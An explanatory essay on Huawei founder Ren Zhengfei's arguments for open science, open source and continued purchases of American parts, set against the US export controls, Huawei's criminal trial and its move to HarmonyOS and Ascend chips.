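# Ren Zhengfei on globalization, open cooperation and a divided technology world

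## Ren, Huawei and the American restrictions

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips. The United States began cutting the company off from American technology in 2019. Since then Ren has publicly argued that science and open-source software should stay global, that Huawei should keep buying American parts wherever the law allows, and that splitting the technology world in two harms everyone. His position is unusual because Huawei is a chief target of the split and also one of the main companies building its Chinese half.

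Ren grew up in Guizhou, a poor province in south-west China, and studied building engineering in Chongqing. In 1974 he joined the army's engineering corps, where he worked as a technician on a chemical-fibre plant, and in 1978 he joined the Communist Party. When the army shrank in the early 1980s, he moved to Shenzhen and took a job at a state company. He resigned after losing more than 2 million yuan to a swindler, and founded Huawei with partners in 1987. At 82 he is still its chief executive (Stan, 2026, *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*), though he holds only around one per cent of the shares. Employees hold the rest through an arrangement that outsiders have found opaque. American officials have long cited his party membership and army years as grounds for suspicion.

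Huawei started out reselling other firms' telephone switches and then learned to build its own. It now employs more than 200,000 people and spends over $27 billion a year on research and development. Its core business is still networks, but it also sells phones, which run its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and designs chips, including the Ascend line of AI processors, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. But Stan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. To compensate, Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips into one system.

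### How the restrictions work

Washington had kept Huawei's equipment out of American carriers' networks for years before 2019. But the restrictions Ren mostly talks about are export controls, government rules that limit which goods, software and know-how firms may sell or send abroad, and to whom.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. The formal ground was a federal indictment over business in Iran, not spying. The department refused licences for Huawei by default, and the company lost Qualcomm and Intel processors, American chip-design software, and Google's apps on its new phones, although it could keep using the open-source core of Android. But temporary licences let Huawei keep existing networks and phones running until August 2020. Commerce also later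 allowed Intel to sell it laptop processors and Qualcomm to sell it 4G phone chips, before revoking such licences in May 2024.

The list covered only American goods and foreign goods with enough American content (usually a quarter of the value), so TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, could keep making chips that Huawei had designed. The Commerce Department closed this gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip. The version issued in May 2020 covered chips made to Huawei's designs. In August, Commerce extended it to chips of any design if Huawei was a party to the sale, which stopped the company from buying a rival's processors off the shelf. The rule was probably the most damaging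 of all the measures against Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September, and in November Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

The controls of October 2022 applied to China as a whole. American firms now needed a licence to sell any Chinese buyer the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the machines for making advanced chips. Huawei had already lost access to these chips, but the new controls also restricted the Chinese factories that might produce advanced processors for it. Those factories could no longer freely buy American tools, and American engineers could no longer work on those production lines without permission.

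Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady widening of the controls since then, "albeit in fits and starts". For example, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May before enforcing it.

In the same announcement the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, warned that using Ascend chips could break American law. The warning put Huawei's customers at risk, whereas earlier measures had limited what Huawei itself could obtain. The bureau based it on the foreign direct product rule, under which a Chinese designer needs a licence to have an advanced AI chip made with American tools, so anyone who uses an Ascend chip may be handling illegally made goods. The bureau first warned about use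 anywhere in the world, then softened the wording but kept the guidance. It had some reason for suspicion, because analysts who took apart an Ascend processor in 2024 had found silicon from TSMC inside. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part, though Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. Huawei could go on selling Ascend chips in China, but its prospects abroad got worse, at least among companies with American business to protect.

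The newest measure, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent. It is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

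Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Huawei can therefore no longer count on renting abroad, at scale, the chips it may not buy. The rule also tightens the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for outside designers, which is how TSMC's silicon seems to have reached the Ascend.

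### The American case and Huawei's answer

The oldest American worry about Huawei is the security of the networks it equips. A carrier's equipment handles everyone's traffic, and the maker services and updates it for years, so a government with power over the maker could in principle listen in or switch equipment off. The House Intelligence Committee argued this in 2012. China's 2017 intelligence law strengthened this argument by obliging organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The argument is based on what Beijing could compel Huawei to do, so it does not depend on Huawei having already spied.

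Ren responded in January 2019 by telling foreign reporters that no government had ever asked him for improper information and that he would refuse if one did. An American official could believe him and still doubt that he would be free to refuse. Britain went further than most countries in checking the equipment itself, through a centre that inspected Huawei's code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious faults in Huawei's software engineering, but said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. A year later Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks anyway. The government said this was because the American chip rules had made Huawei's future supplies too hard to vet.

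The rest of the American case concerns Huawei's conduct, and a jury has now heard it. It began in December 2018, when Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren's daughter, on an American warrant. Prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's dealings in Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei and its CFO Meng Wanzhou Charged with Financial Fraud* (2019) made public 13 counts against Meng, Huawei and two affiliates. Huawei pleaded not guilty in March 2019.

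In February 2020 prosecutors added racketeering and the theft of trade secrets to the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* alleges that Huawei offered bonuses to employees who brought in competitors' confidential information, and that it used internal code names for sanctioned countries ("A2" for Iran, "A9" for North Korea). It also alleges that Skycom, which prosecutors called Huawei's unofficial subsidiary, helped the Iranian government with domestic surveillance, including during the Tehran demonstrations of 2009.

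Meng spent almost three years in Vancouver fighting extradition. In September 2021 she signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the defendant keeps to the terms. According to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*, she "admitted to deceiving" HSBC, although she formally pleaded not guilty. She flew home, and China released two Canadians it was holding. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, call this a prisoner swap.

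Huawei's own trial opened in Brooklyn in September 2026 and lasted more than two months. The prosecution called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called 15, according to Freifeld (2026) in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*. On 24 November the jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge.

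The second acquittal matters a good deal because prosecutors had used the racketeering count to argue that Huawei was a criminal enterprise, with a tone "set at the top". Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called it "the only count that brought all of the allegations together", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026). The jury found that Huawei had committed serious crimes, but the government did not persuade it that the company was a criminal enterprise. No count charged espionage, so the trial left the network-security argument largely unchanged.

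Huawei will appeal. The court is due to sentence it in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars. The defence had told jurors that prosecutors built their case from isolated wrongdoing by a few employees, and that much of the supposedly secret material was already public. It conceded that Cisco source code had appeared in Huawei's software more than two decades ago, and said the company had recalled the routers it sold in the United States. Heberlig also pointed to the billions of dollars in licensing fees that Huawei had paid, three quarters of which went to American companies.

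After the verdict Huawei welcomed the racketeering acquittal and called the remaining charges baseless. Its full statement, which Tencent News' *华为声明* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, describes the trade-secret allegations as five civil disputes that the parties had settled over the past twenty years. It also says that no court has ever found that Huawei deliberately infringed intellectual property, or ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. This is carefully worded, since a Seattle jury found in 2017 that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's trade secrets, but not wilfully, and awarded damages only for breach of contract. A conviction for conspiring to steal trade secrets makes the claim much harder to repeat, unless the appeal succeeds.

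### How Ren's words reach the public

Ren rarely spoke to the press before 2019. In January of that year, about six weeks after his daughter's arrest, he spoke with a group of foreign reporters in Shenzhen. A long series of interviews and panel discussions followed, which Huawei's staff transcribed, translated and published at length.

These transcripts are the best source for what Ren argues and why, because they include the questions and give his answers at length. Huawei controlled the published text, but the reporters were in the room and had their own recordings to check it against. Ren speaks in Mandarin and likes proverbs and army metaphors. A translator has to choose between a literal version, which can sound more warlike than he meant, and a smooth one that is less forceful than the original. It is therefore safer to rely on the gist of a long answer than on a single English word.

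His talks to staff become public more haphazardly. Huawei posts some of them on an employee forum that outsiders can read, and others leak. They are good evidence of where he wants the company to spend, what he wants it to cut and how worried he wants employees to be. In August 2022, he told employees that survival had to come first and that everyone should feel the chill, a starker message than a chief executive would give customers. But Ren knows that these talks also reach people outside the company, and an excerpt on Chinese social media may lack the date or the paragraph that explained it.

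Ren's later remarks also reached the public through other channels. Huawei has published minutes of his meetings with coaches and winners of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), who are mostly young, come from many countries and want to hear about science. Because minutes condense what was said, they are a better guide to his themes than to his phrasing. In June 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's own newspaper, ran an interview with him on its front page. Chinese and American negotiators were holding trade talks in London at the time, so the interview shows what Ren was willing to say and the party was glad to print, but not where the two differ. When he spoke to the *New York Times* in October 2026, the reporters chose the quotations, so Huawei didn't control the editing, but readers see less of the surrounding conversation.

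Ren could have sincerely held one set of views and still sounded conciliatory to foreign reporters and embattled to his staff. Through the reporters he met in 2019, he was addressing carriers deciding whether to keep buying from Huawei and governments deciding whether to let them. His daughter was fighting extradition and his company was under indictment, so an angry remark could have hurt him in court as well as in the market. His employees needed a reason to work through nights redesigning products around missing parts. His claims are most credible where he makes them to both audiences.

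## No retaliation, and American parts where allowed

Ren set out both positions in May 2019, within days of when Huawei was added to the Entity List. On 24 May, Bloomberg asked him about calls in China for Beijing to retaliate against Apple. He answered that this would not happen, and that if it did, "I'll be the first to protest". TechCentral, which carried Bloomberg's story on the interview, cites an estimate by Goldman Sachs analysts that a Chinese ban could cost Apple nearly a third of its profit.

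He told Bloomberg that his reason was gratitude. Without Apple there would be no mobile internet, he said, and a student does not turn on his teacher. Three days earlier he had given Chinese reporters a more practical reason, transcribed in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019). American companies have to obey American law, he said, so the blame lay with "some US politicians" and attacking the companies would hurt the wrong people. Many of those companies were then asking Washington for permission to keep selling to Huawei, so an attack would also have hurt Huawei's best advocates in the United States. He also had a commercial interest in Apple doing well. He described Apple's high prices as an umbrella that shelters smaller firms, and said no other phone maker would survive if Apple sold cheaply.

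Ren's promise to keep buying American parts was more specific. In what he called the "peaceful period", Huawei had followed a "1+1" policy, getting half of its chips from American companies and half from HiSilicon, its own chip-design subsidiary. HiSilicon's chips cost much less, he said, but he would still buy American ones because Huawei "cannot be isolated from the world". He had once written that Huawei should buy at least 50 million chipsets a year from Qualcomm.

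Huawei uses "spare tyre" to mean a part it develops in case a supplier drops out. A reporter told Ren that a Chinese internet celebrity had asked why Huawei would wait for a blowout if its spare tyres were any good. Ren replied that a company that fits its own parts everywhere is trying to dominate its industry, whereas Huawei wanted its partners to be financially healthy. He gave a more practical reason ten months later, in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with South China Morning Post* (2020). If Huawei stopped buying from other companies just because its own chips were cheaper, he said, they would be reluctant to sell to it when it got into trouble, "and we would collapse".

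So the higher price works like an insurance premium. Huawei's own chips protect it if a supplier drops out, and its orders keep suppliers willing to help if those chips fall short. This insures Huawei against reluctant suppliers, but in 2019 the US government restricted sales by suppliers that were willing to help.

Huawei did not always pay more for American parts. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, recalled in 2020 that Intel's chief executive had once urged him to use Intel processors in base stations. Xu had answered that he would love to if the processors matched Huawei's own chips on performance and cost.

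Ren also overstated how secure Huawei's supply of its own chips was. He told the Chinese reporters that Huawei could manufacture all the high-end chips it needed, but HiSilicon only designed them, and TSMC made the most advanced ones. When a reporter asked what would happen if Washington put pressure on TSMC, Ren said not to worry because it was not happening, but it did happen a year later. The American venture capital firm a16z published translated highlights of the same interview as *Field Notes* (2019), in which Ren sounds less sure of himself. There he says that Huawei must now use its own chips "even if these chips are not ready", while in Huawei's English version it will use them "on a rolling basis when necessary".

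Ren was much less friendly in some of his other remarks that week. When Bloomberg asked whether Huawei might become part of a trade deal, he said that even if the United States wanted to buy Huawei's products in future, "I may not sell to them". According to TechCentral, this was the only moment when he lost his composure. He added that he might not answer if Trump telephoned, and that Americans were more likely to be stealing Huawei's technology than the other way round. Taken literally, a refusal to sell is retaliation, but the remark looks more like a flash of temper than a policy. Three days earlier he had said that Huawei might even sell chips to American companies, and by September he was offering to license its 5G technology to a Western buyer.

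### Lawsuits, patents and Beijing's measures

Ren had predicted that the Chinese state would leave Apple alone, but he could speak only for himself and, to some extent, for Huawei.

Huawei was already suing the American government when he spoke. In March 2019 it had asked a federal court in Texas to strike down a law that bars federal agencies and their contractors from using its equipment. Anderson (2020), in *U.S. judge dismisses Huawei suit over government contracts ban*, reports that Huawei argued the law singled it out for punishment, denied it due process and amounted to a "death penalty". Judge Amos Mazzant dismissed the case in February 2020. He held that Congress had the authority to impose the ban and that federal contracts are "a privilege, not a constitutionally guaranteed right", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

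When Bloomberg suggested that legal action might inflame tensions, Ren said that the United States and Canada had sued first and Huawei was only defending itself. That isn't quite right, since the Texas case was a new challenge to a statute, not a counterclaim in the criminal case. But the suit is hard to see as retaliation, because Huawei was asking an American judge to apply the American constitution, and no American company stood to lose by it.

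The claim against Verizon, one of the largest American carriers, is less clear-cut. In June 2019, a month after the blacklisting, Reuters reported that Huawei wanted more than $1 billion from Verizon for the use of over 230 patents (Shepardson, Brittain and Freifeld, 2021). Huawei sued in February 2020 over a dozen patents, in areas such as computer networking and video communications. Verizon countersued and called the suits "nothing more than a PR stunt" and "a sneak attack", according to IT Pro's *Huawei, Verizon settle patent lawsuit*. A jury trial opened in Texas in July 2021, and the companies settled within about a week. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei, Verizon Settle Suits on Patent Royalties Mid-Trial* (2021) reports that both companies said they were pleased with the confidential terms.

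Huawei's demand that Verizon pay for its patents could be seen as retaliation. It became public just after the blacklisting, when Huawei had little business left to lose in the United States. Verizon had not written the export rules, and Ren had said nobody should punish companies for their government's decisions. But Huawei asked only that Verizon pay for the patents or stop using them, as American patent owners ask of Chinese companies, and Huawei had itself paid large licence fees to American firms. Verizon also did not remain a special case for long. Engadget's *Verizon settles with Huawei over patent disagreement* describes Huawei's plan, announced in early 2021, to earn more from patents generally, with up to $1.3 billion expected over the three years to the end of 2021.

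The second answer is stronger, because charging for a technology is close to the opposite of withholding it. Still, the restrictions probably removed a reason for Huawei to be lenient with American carriers. Because the settlement is secret, outsiders cannot tell how strong the claim was.

Huawei came closest to a threat on 31 March 2020. Washington was considering a rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and a reporter from the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, asked Eric Xu how the company would respond. According to the transcript Huawei (2020) published, Xu said that Beijing would not "just stand by" while Washington destroyed Huawei. He said Beijing could cite security concerns, as Washington had, and ban American companies' 5G chips along with any base station, smartphone or other device that contained them. Such a ban would have covered Apple's first 5G phones,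 which used Qualcomm's chips and were months from launch. Ren had said he would protest against this kind of measure.

Xu was drawing on a *China Daily* report from two days before, and he said he hoped none of it would happen, because opening "Pandora's box" would hurt the whole industry. But when a chairman describes the reprisal in that much detail, he is using Beijing's power as leverage, which Ren had been careful not to do. Washington still issued the rule in May, and Beijing took no action against American 5G chips.

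The Chinese state did act in other ways. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a report by an American think tank that opposes both the controls on Huawei and China's subsidies to it, finds no formal retaliation for the blacklisting but lists several measures that it regards as a response:

- In May 2019 Beijing announced an Unreliable Entity List of its own, which gives it a legal basis for penalising foreign companies. It has since used the list as a bargaining tool in trade talks.
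- A few months later, executives of Cisco, the American network-equipment maker, said that Chinese state-owned companies no longer invited it to bid for contracts.
- In December 2019 Beijing told government agencies to replace foreign hardware and software by 2022.

Beijing's motives are hard to separate, because it had wanted to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology long before 2019 and might have ordered the phase-out anyway. Huawei gained regardless of the motive, because it competes with Cisco for the same customers.

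In September 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had told officials at central government agencies not to use iPhones at work. The foreign ministry denied that China had issued any ban. The reported order was far narrower than the measures against Apple that people had discussed in 2019, and Ren does not seem to have objected to it in public.

### What Huawei bought

Huawei bought $70 billion worth of parts in 2018, about $11 billion of it from American firms, according to CNN's *Losing Huawei as a customer could cost US tech companies $11 billion* (2019). Xu put its American purchases for 2019 at $18.7 billion, though Huawei was on the Entity List for most of that year (TechNode, 2020). Ren repeated the figure in April 2020, when he said he had no intention of dropping his American suppliers (Law, *Huawei CEO*, 2020).

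The 70% rise in Huawei's American purchases in the year it was blacklisted may partly reflect stockpiling, rather than just a promise kept, because a company that expects to lose its suppliers buys as much as it can beforehand. Huawei had probably started stockpiling in 2018, when American sanctions nearly put its smaller Chinese rival ZTE out of business. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered a claim to this effect plausible, and ITIF found that Huawei's stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, grew by more than 86% between 2017 and 2018. The purchase figures also come from Huawei, which wanted to show Washington that it was a good customer.

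The licences that Intel and Qualcomm received in late 2020 are a better test, because by then the panic buying was over. Huawei used them until Washington revoked them in May 2024. ITIF reports that Qualcomm took in $560 million from Huawei between October 2023 and May 2024. During that period Huawei was again putting an advanced chip of its own into phones, so it was buying American chips alongside its own, much as Ren had said it would. It may also have needed more chips than Chinese factories could supply. Its laptops ran Windows until Microsoft's licence expired in March 2025, after which Huawei reportedly moved them to HarmonyOS.

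Ren had asked for much more than this. In February 2021, in his first public remarks after Joe Biden's inauguration, he said he hoped for an "open policy" that would let Huawei buy "large volumes" of American equipment and materials, Caixin Global (2021) reports. He also said he would welcome a call from Biden, a change from his remark about Trump's calls in 2019. By then Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier and sold Honor, so he was in a weak position. He argued that open trade would benefit American firms too, according to Arab News' *Huawei CEO hopes for reset with US from Biden administration*. But Biden kept the restrictions.

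The evidence that American suppliers suffered is mixed. ITIF estimates that they lost at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that does research for the American government, studied the measures of 2019 and 2020 and found that they hurt the profits of only one supplier, NeoPhotonics, which had earned almost half its revenue from Huawei. Both findings could be true, since a company can lose a customer and still do well. But ITIF's figure is probably too high, because ITIF assumes that American firms used to receive a third of Huawei's operating costs. According to Huawei, they received about 16% of what it spent on purchases in 2018, and purchases are only part of operating costs.

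Meanwhile, Huawei was designing American parts out of its products. In early 2023 Ren said that it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards since the restrictions began, figures that ITIF also cites. These changes make the "1+1" policy hard to restore even if Washington lifts the restrictions, because a board built around a Chinese part often needs another redesign before it can take an American one. By Ren's insurance argument, Huawei also has to keep ordering from the Chinese suppliers who helped it through. By June 2025 he was arguing that China could shrug off American chip controls (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design*). That August, ITIF notes, Huawei claimed to have built a whole ecosystem without American technology. Ren originally promised American companies half of his chip orders, but Huawei may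 no longer have that many orders to give them.

### When Beijing also has to allow it

In 2019, Ren told Bloomberg that Huawei would buy from American companies if Washington allowed them to sell. He did not mention Chinese permission, because it was not required at the time.

That had changed by the autumn of 2025, and selling an American chip in China now required approval from both the American and Chinese governments. Nvidia had designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, to comply with the American controls. Washington banned its export to China that year and relented in July. According to ITIF, Nvidia halted production in August after pushback from the Chinese government, and reports followed in September that Beijing had barred Chinese technology companies from buying the chip, citing cybersecurity.

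Ren has little room to resist this, because he excused his American suppliers in 2019 on the grounds that companies must obey their own country's laws, and the same principle obliges Huawei to obey Beijing. His promise to buy American parts now covers only what both governments permit, which could shrink to nothing without him breaking that promise.

### Whether the promises cost anything

A sceptic could argue that Ren conceded nothing. Huawei needed American chips and software, so he was promising to buy what he already wanted. The company had little to retaliate with, since it sold hardly anything in the United States apart from equipment for some rural networks. Its patents were the one thing it could use against American companies, and it did use them, though only to ask for money.

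Ren used his influence in China to discourage anger at the United States. On 21 May a reporter from *Caijing*, a business magazine, told him that some Chinese now treated support for Huawei as a test of patriotism. Ren replied that his own children preferred Apple's products, that phones are only commodities and that "we must never stir populism". Remarks like the one about his children had already annoyed Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, which sells its phones. Ren also said Huawei had sent out a notice discouraging patriotic slogans after someone shouted one at a company rally. In March 2020 he said that nobody would hear an anti-American slogan anywhere in the company, and that it had posted articles from the US Department of Defense on its intranet for staff to learn from.

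Ren had selfish reasons to oppose Chinese retaliation against Apple. It would have supported the American claim that Huawei and the Chinese state act as one, just as European governments were deciding whether to keep Huawei's equipment. But his promise to protest also went against Huawei's commercial interest. Huawei was one of Apple's main rivals in China, with 37% of the phone market in 2019 by ITIF's count, and a ban would have sent many of Apple's customers to Huawei. Nvidia is now in a similar position, and by the same reasoning Ren ought to object when Beijing keeps its chips out. That would go further against Huawei's interest, because its own Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative.

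## Open science and open source

Ren's case for open science rests on a distinction he drew in October 2024, when he met coaches and winners of the ICPC. He said that theory is public and research has no borders, however much conflict there is in the world, but that engineering and technology do have borders. According to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*, Geopolitechs' translation of the discussion, his reason was that companies may choose not to disclose their engineering and technology work.

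On this view, theorems and published papers belong to everyone, and a government does wrong when it cuts scientists off from each other's papers. Huawei is still entitled to keep its chip layouts and manufacturing recipes private, because those belong to the company that made them. A year later, in the minutes that Huawei released as *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), Ren also divided the work between universities and companies. Universities go "from zero to one", and it doesn't matter if they fail, because they train people along the way. Companies turn the results into products. He told a doctoral student from Princeton that Huawei doesn't do science at all, and that "scientist" is only a job title there.

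Open-source software is engineering, so under Ren's rule its makers could keep it to themselves, but they have chosen to share it. The rule permits this without requiring it, and Ren's arguments for open source are practical.

### What China took from abroad

Ren's main argument for openness draws on Chinese history. He told the contestants in November 2025 that China was isolated before the market reforms that began in 1978. It then adopted foreign inventions without clashing with its own civilisation, he said, and the economy grew explosively. Ships, trains and clocks had all come from Europe, many of them from small countries. He concluded that China "needs to become even more open", which is advice to Beijing rather than Washington. The year before, he had praised the United States for its openness and warned that anyone who is closed off will fall behind, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei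 founder and CEO once again praises US tech giants*.

The history supports a weaker claim than Ren's. Access to foreign technology clearly helped China, but it is much less clear that being selective about it would have slowed the country's growth. China also freed prices and allowed private companies in those decades, and it opened selectively, steering foreign manufacturers into joint ventures and later blocking Google and Facebook.

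Huawei's own past is better evidence, though mainly for open trade. Eric Xu described it in an essay for *Time* in November 2026, which Tencent News carried in Chinese. After touring several American technology companies in 1997, Ren hired IBM to redesign how Huawei developed products and chose what to invest in. Huawei had paid IBM almost $600 million in consulting fees by 2006. Xu credits the resulting system with letting the company manage a research and development staff that grew from 10,000 to 110,000. The case has little bearing on open science because IBM was selling know-how, which Ren says companies may keep secret.

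### The weather model

The example Ren gave in November 2025 concerns open science. He said a 22-year-old Huawei engineer proposed the world's best weather model, and Huawei developed it with data from Europe's meteorological satellites. He offered it as proof that China can produce original work. Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, an unofficial translation, gives the weaker claim "one of the best".

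Kaifeng Bi and five colleagues at Huawei described the weather-forecasting model Pangu-Weather in *Nature* in July 2023. Their data came from ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes ERA5 by running old observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations through a modern forecasting model. The European Union pays for this work, and anyone may download the data for free.

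A conventional forecast solves the equations of the atmosphere step by step on a supercomputer. Bi and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 39 years of ERA5 data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. On data from 2018, their model beat the European centre's main forecast on the variables they tested, up to a week ahead, and ran about 10,000 times faster. Its average error in locating tropical cyclones three days ahead was about 120 km, against 162 km for the European forecast. It did not predict rainfall, and it tended to underestimate extremes. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on the same data, overtook it within months, so "one of the best" is the safer translation.

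If Europe had closed the data, Huawei would have had to use something like China's own reconstruction, which is coarser and has one reading every six hours. It could probably still have built a model, but a worse one. This is Ren's best example because the European centre, which gave the data away, got something useful back. It soon began publishing Pangu-Weather's forecasts beside its own, and later built an AI model itself.

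However, the model depended on American hardware as well as open data. Bi and colleagues trained each network for 16 days on 192 Nvidia processors, hardware of the kind that Washington now restricts.

### Basic research and the *People's Daily*

The *People's Daily* headlined its June 2025 interview with Ren "The more open a country is, the more it drives us to progress", as translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025). In *Huawei isn't going away*, Goldkorn (2025) found the headline unusual after a decade of tightening control in China, though he did not expect policy to change with it. He also quotes Manoj Kewalramani, who follows the newspaper closely, as saying that it rarely gives a chief executive such prominence.

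Ren spent much of the interview on basic research. He said Huawei spends about 180 billion yuan ($25 billion) a year on research and development, of which about 60 billion goes to theoretical work with no performance targets. The remaining 120 billion goes to products, and the company assesses those results. Ren said that without theory there would be no breakthroughs, and "we'll never catch up with the U.S."

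Ren's figure of 60 billion yuan, more than $8 billion, may rest on a broad definition of fundamental research. A press release for the ICPC finals (PR Newswire, 2024) gives a figure of over $3 billion a year, which apparently comes from Huawei itself.

Some of the money goes to a mathematics centre in France, which Ren described to the 2024 contestants. He said that winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, work there on problems that computing may face in 10 to 20 years. He also said he can't follow them, even with a technical interpreter. Huawei lets them "talk nonsense" and keeps funding them in case their ideas turn out to make sense.

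But his economic argument for basic research is about self-reliance and has little to do with openness. He told the newspaper that foreign products are expensive because their prices include the cost of foreign research, so China pays for research either way and might as well pay its own people. This argument is compatible with openness only if China publishes the research it pays for.

Ren said nobody can strangle software because it consists of symbols, code and algorithms, and thousands of open-source communities will meet China's needs. This is too sweeping, because engineers need chip-design software to lay out an advanced chip, and no open-source replacement comes close. When the interview appeared, Washington had just told the main suppliers of that software to stop selling to China, and it did not lift the order until July.

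### Why export controls mostly miss open code

American export rules exempt software and technology that their owners have published, meaning that anyone may obtain them and pass them on. They also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The reasons are partly practical, because a licence controls a transfer from one party to another, and once code is on a public website there is no particular transfer left to control. They are also constitutional, since American courts in the 1990s treated source code as a form of speech.

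American law draws almost the same line as Ren does between open science and open source on one side and commercial technology on the other. His dispute with Washington is over chips, machines and commercial software, where he says borders are normal.

The exemption covers only published code. An American company still can't freely give Huawei private technical help or sell it closed add-ons, and Huawei still needs chips to run the code. A project's managers can also exclude people. In October 2024, the month of Ren's first remarks, the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from their posts because of sanctions. The developers could still use the code but no longer had a say in it. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for processor designs, moved from the United States to Switzerland because members feared something similar.

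### From Android to HarmonyOS

Huawei's own phones have been a test of Ren's claim about software. After 2019, Huawei kept using the open core of Android, which Google had already licensed to everyone, so its phones could still run Android apps. But new models lacked Google's app shop and the background services that many apps rely on. Chinese customers hardly noticed, since Google's services were already blocked in China, but sales in Europe collapsed.

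HarmonyOS first appeared on a television in August 2019 and on phones in 2021. The phone version still contained Android's open-source code and ran Android apps. Huawei gave HarmonyOS's basic layer to a Chinese foundation as an open-source project, OpenHarmony, that other companies could build on. According to TMTPost's *Ren Zhengfei*, Ren later said that more than 30 Chinese operating systems had been built on it and that HarmonyOS had about 600 million users.

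Huawei then dropped support for Android apps in HarmonyOS Next. It released a test version in June 2024, as China Daily's *Huawei invites developers to join HarmonyOS Next for enhanced gaming experiences* (2024) reports, and asked developers to write apps specially for it. By Huawei's count, the new system had more than 20,000 apps and "atomic services" (small programs that need no installation) by the end of 2024, while Google's app store has well over a million apps.

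Ren described such work as forced on him. In October 2024 he said that American tools are very good, but that Huawei "had no choice" except to make its own (TrendForce, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei Recognizes U.S. Tech's Quality*, 2024). That explanation fits the loss of Google's services well, but it fits the decision to drop Android apps less well, because Android's open code was still free to use in 2024. Huawei may have feared that Washington would cut off its access to that code too, but it also gained control over its app store and stopped depending on a rival's design.

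The result resembles what Google had built, with an open base that anyone may use and, on top of it, a closed commercial product with its own app store and services. Chinese writers often present it more as a national achievement than as a contribution to a shared pool of software. Wang, Lyu and Fu (2025), in *Engineering ecological analysis of rise of Huawei's HarmonyOS and its implications*, call it a strategic breakout with lessons for Chinese self-reliance.

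On phones, open code has helped Huawei build a second system. A foreign developer can read OpenHarmony's code, but still has to rewrite an app to reach Huawei's customers.

### Free software for Huawei's chips

Huawei has given away more in AI. It open-sourced MindSpore, its toolkit for building AI models, in 2020. In June 2025 it published two of its Pangu language models, and that August it promised to open-source CANN, the software that lets programs run on its Ascend chips. CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers have learned and that keeps many of them buying Nvidia's chips.

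In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) quotes Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who finds Chinese models generally quite open "in weight" but less so in source. Users can download the trained model but often can't see how its makers produced it. Huawei's Pangu licence also forbids use in the European Union, even though the company's founder says that knowledge has no borders. Publishing the models did at least let outsiders inspect them. Within days an anonymous group alleged that one of them was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

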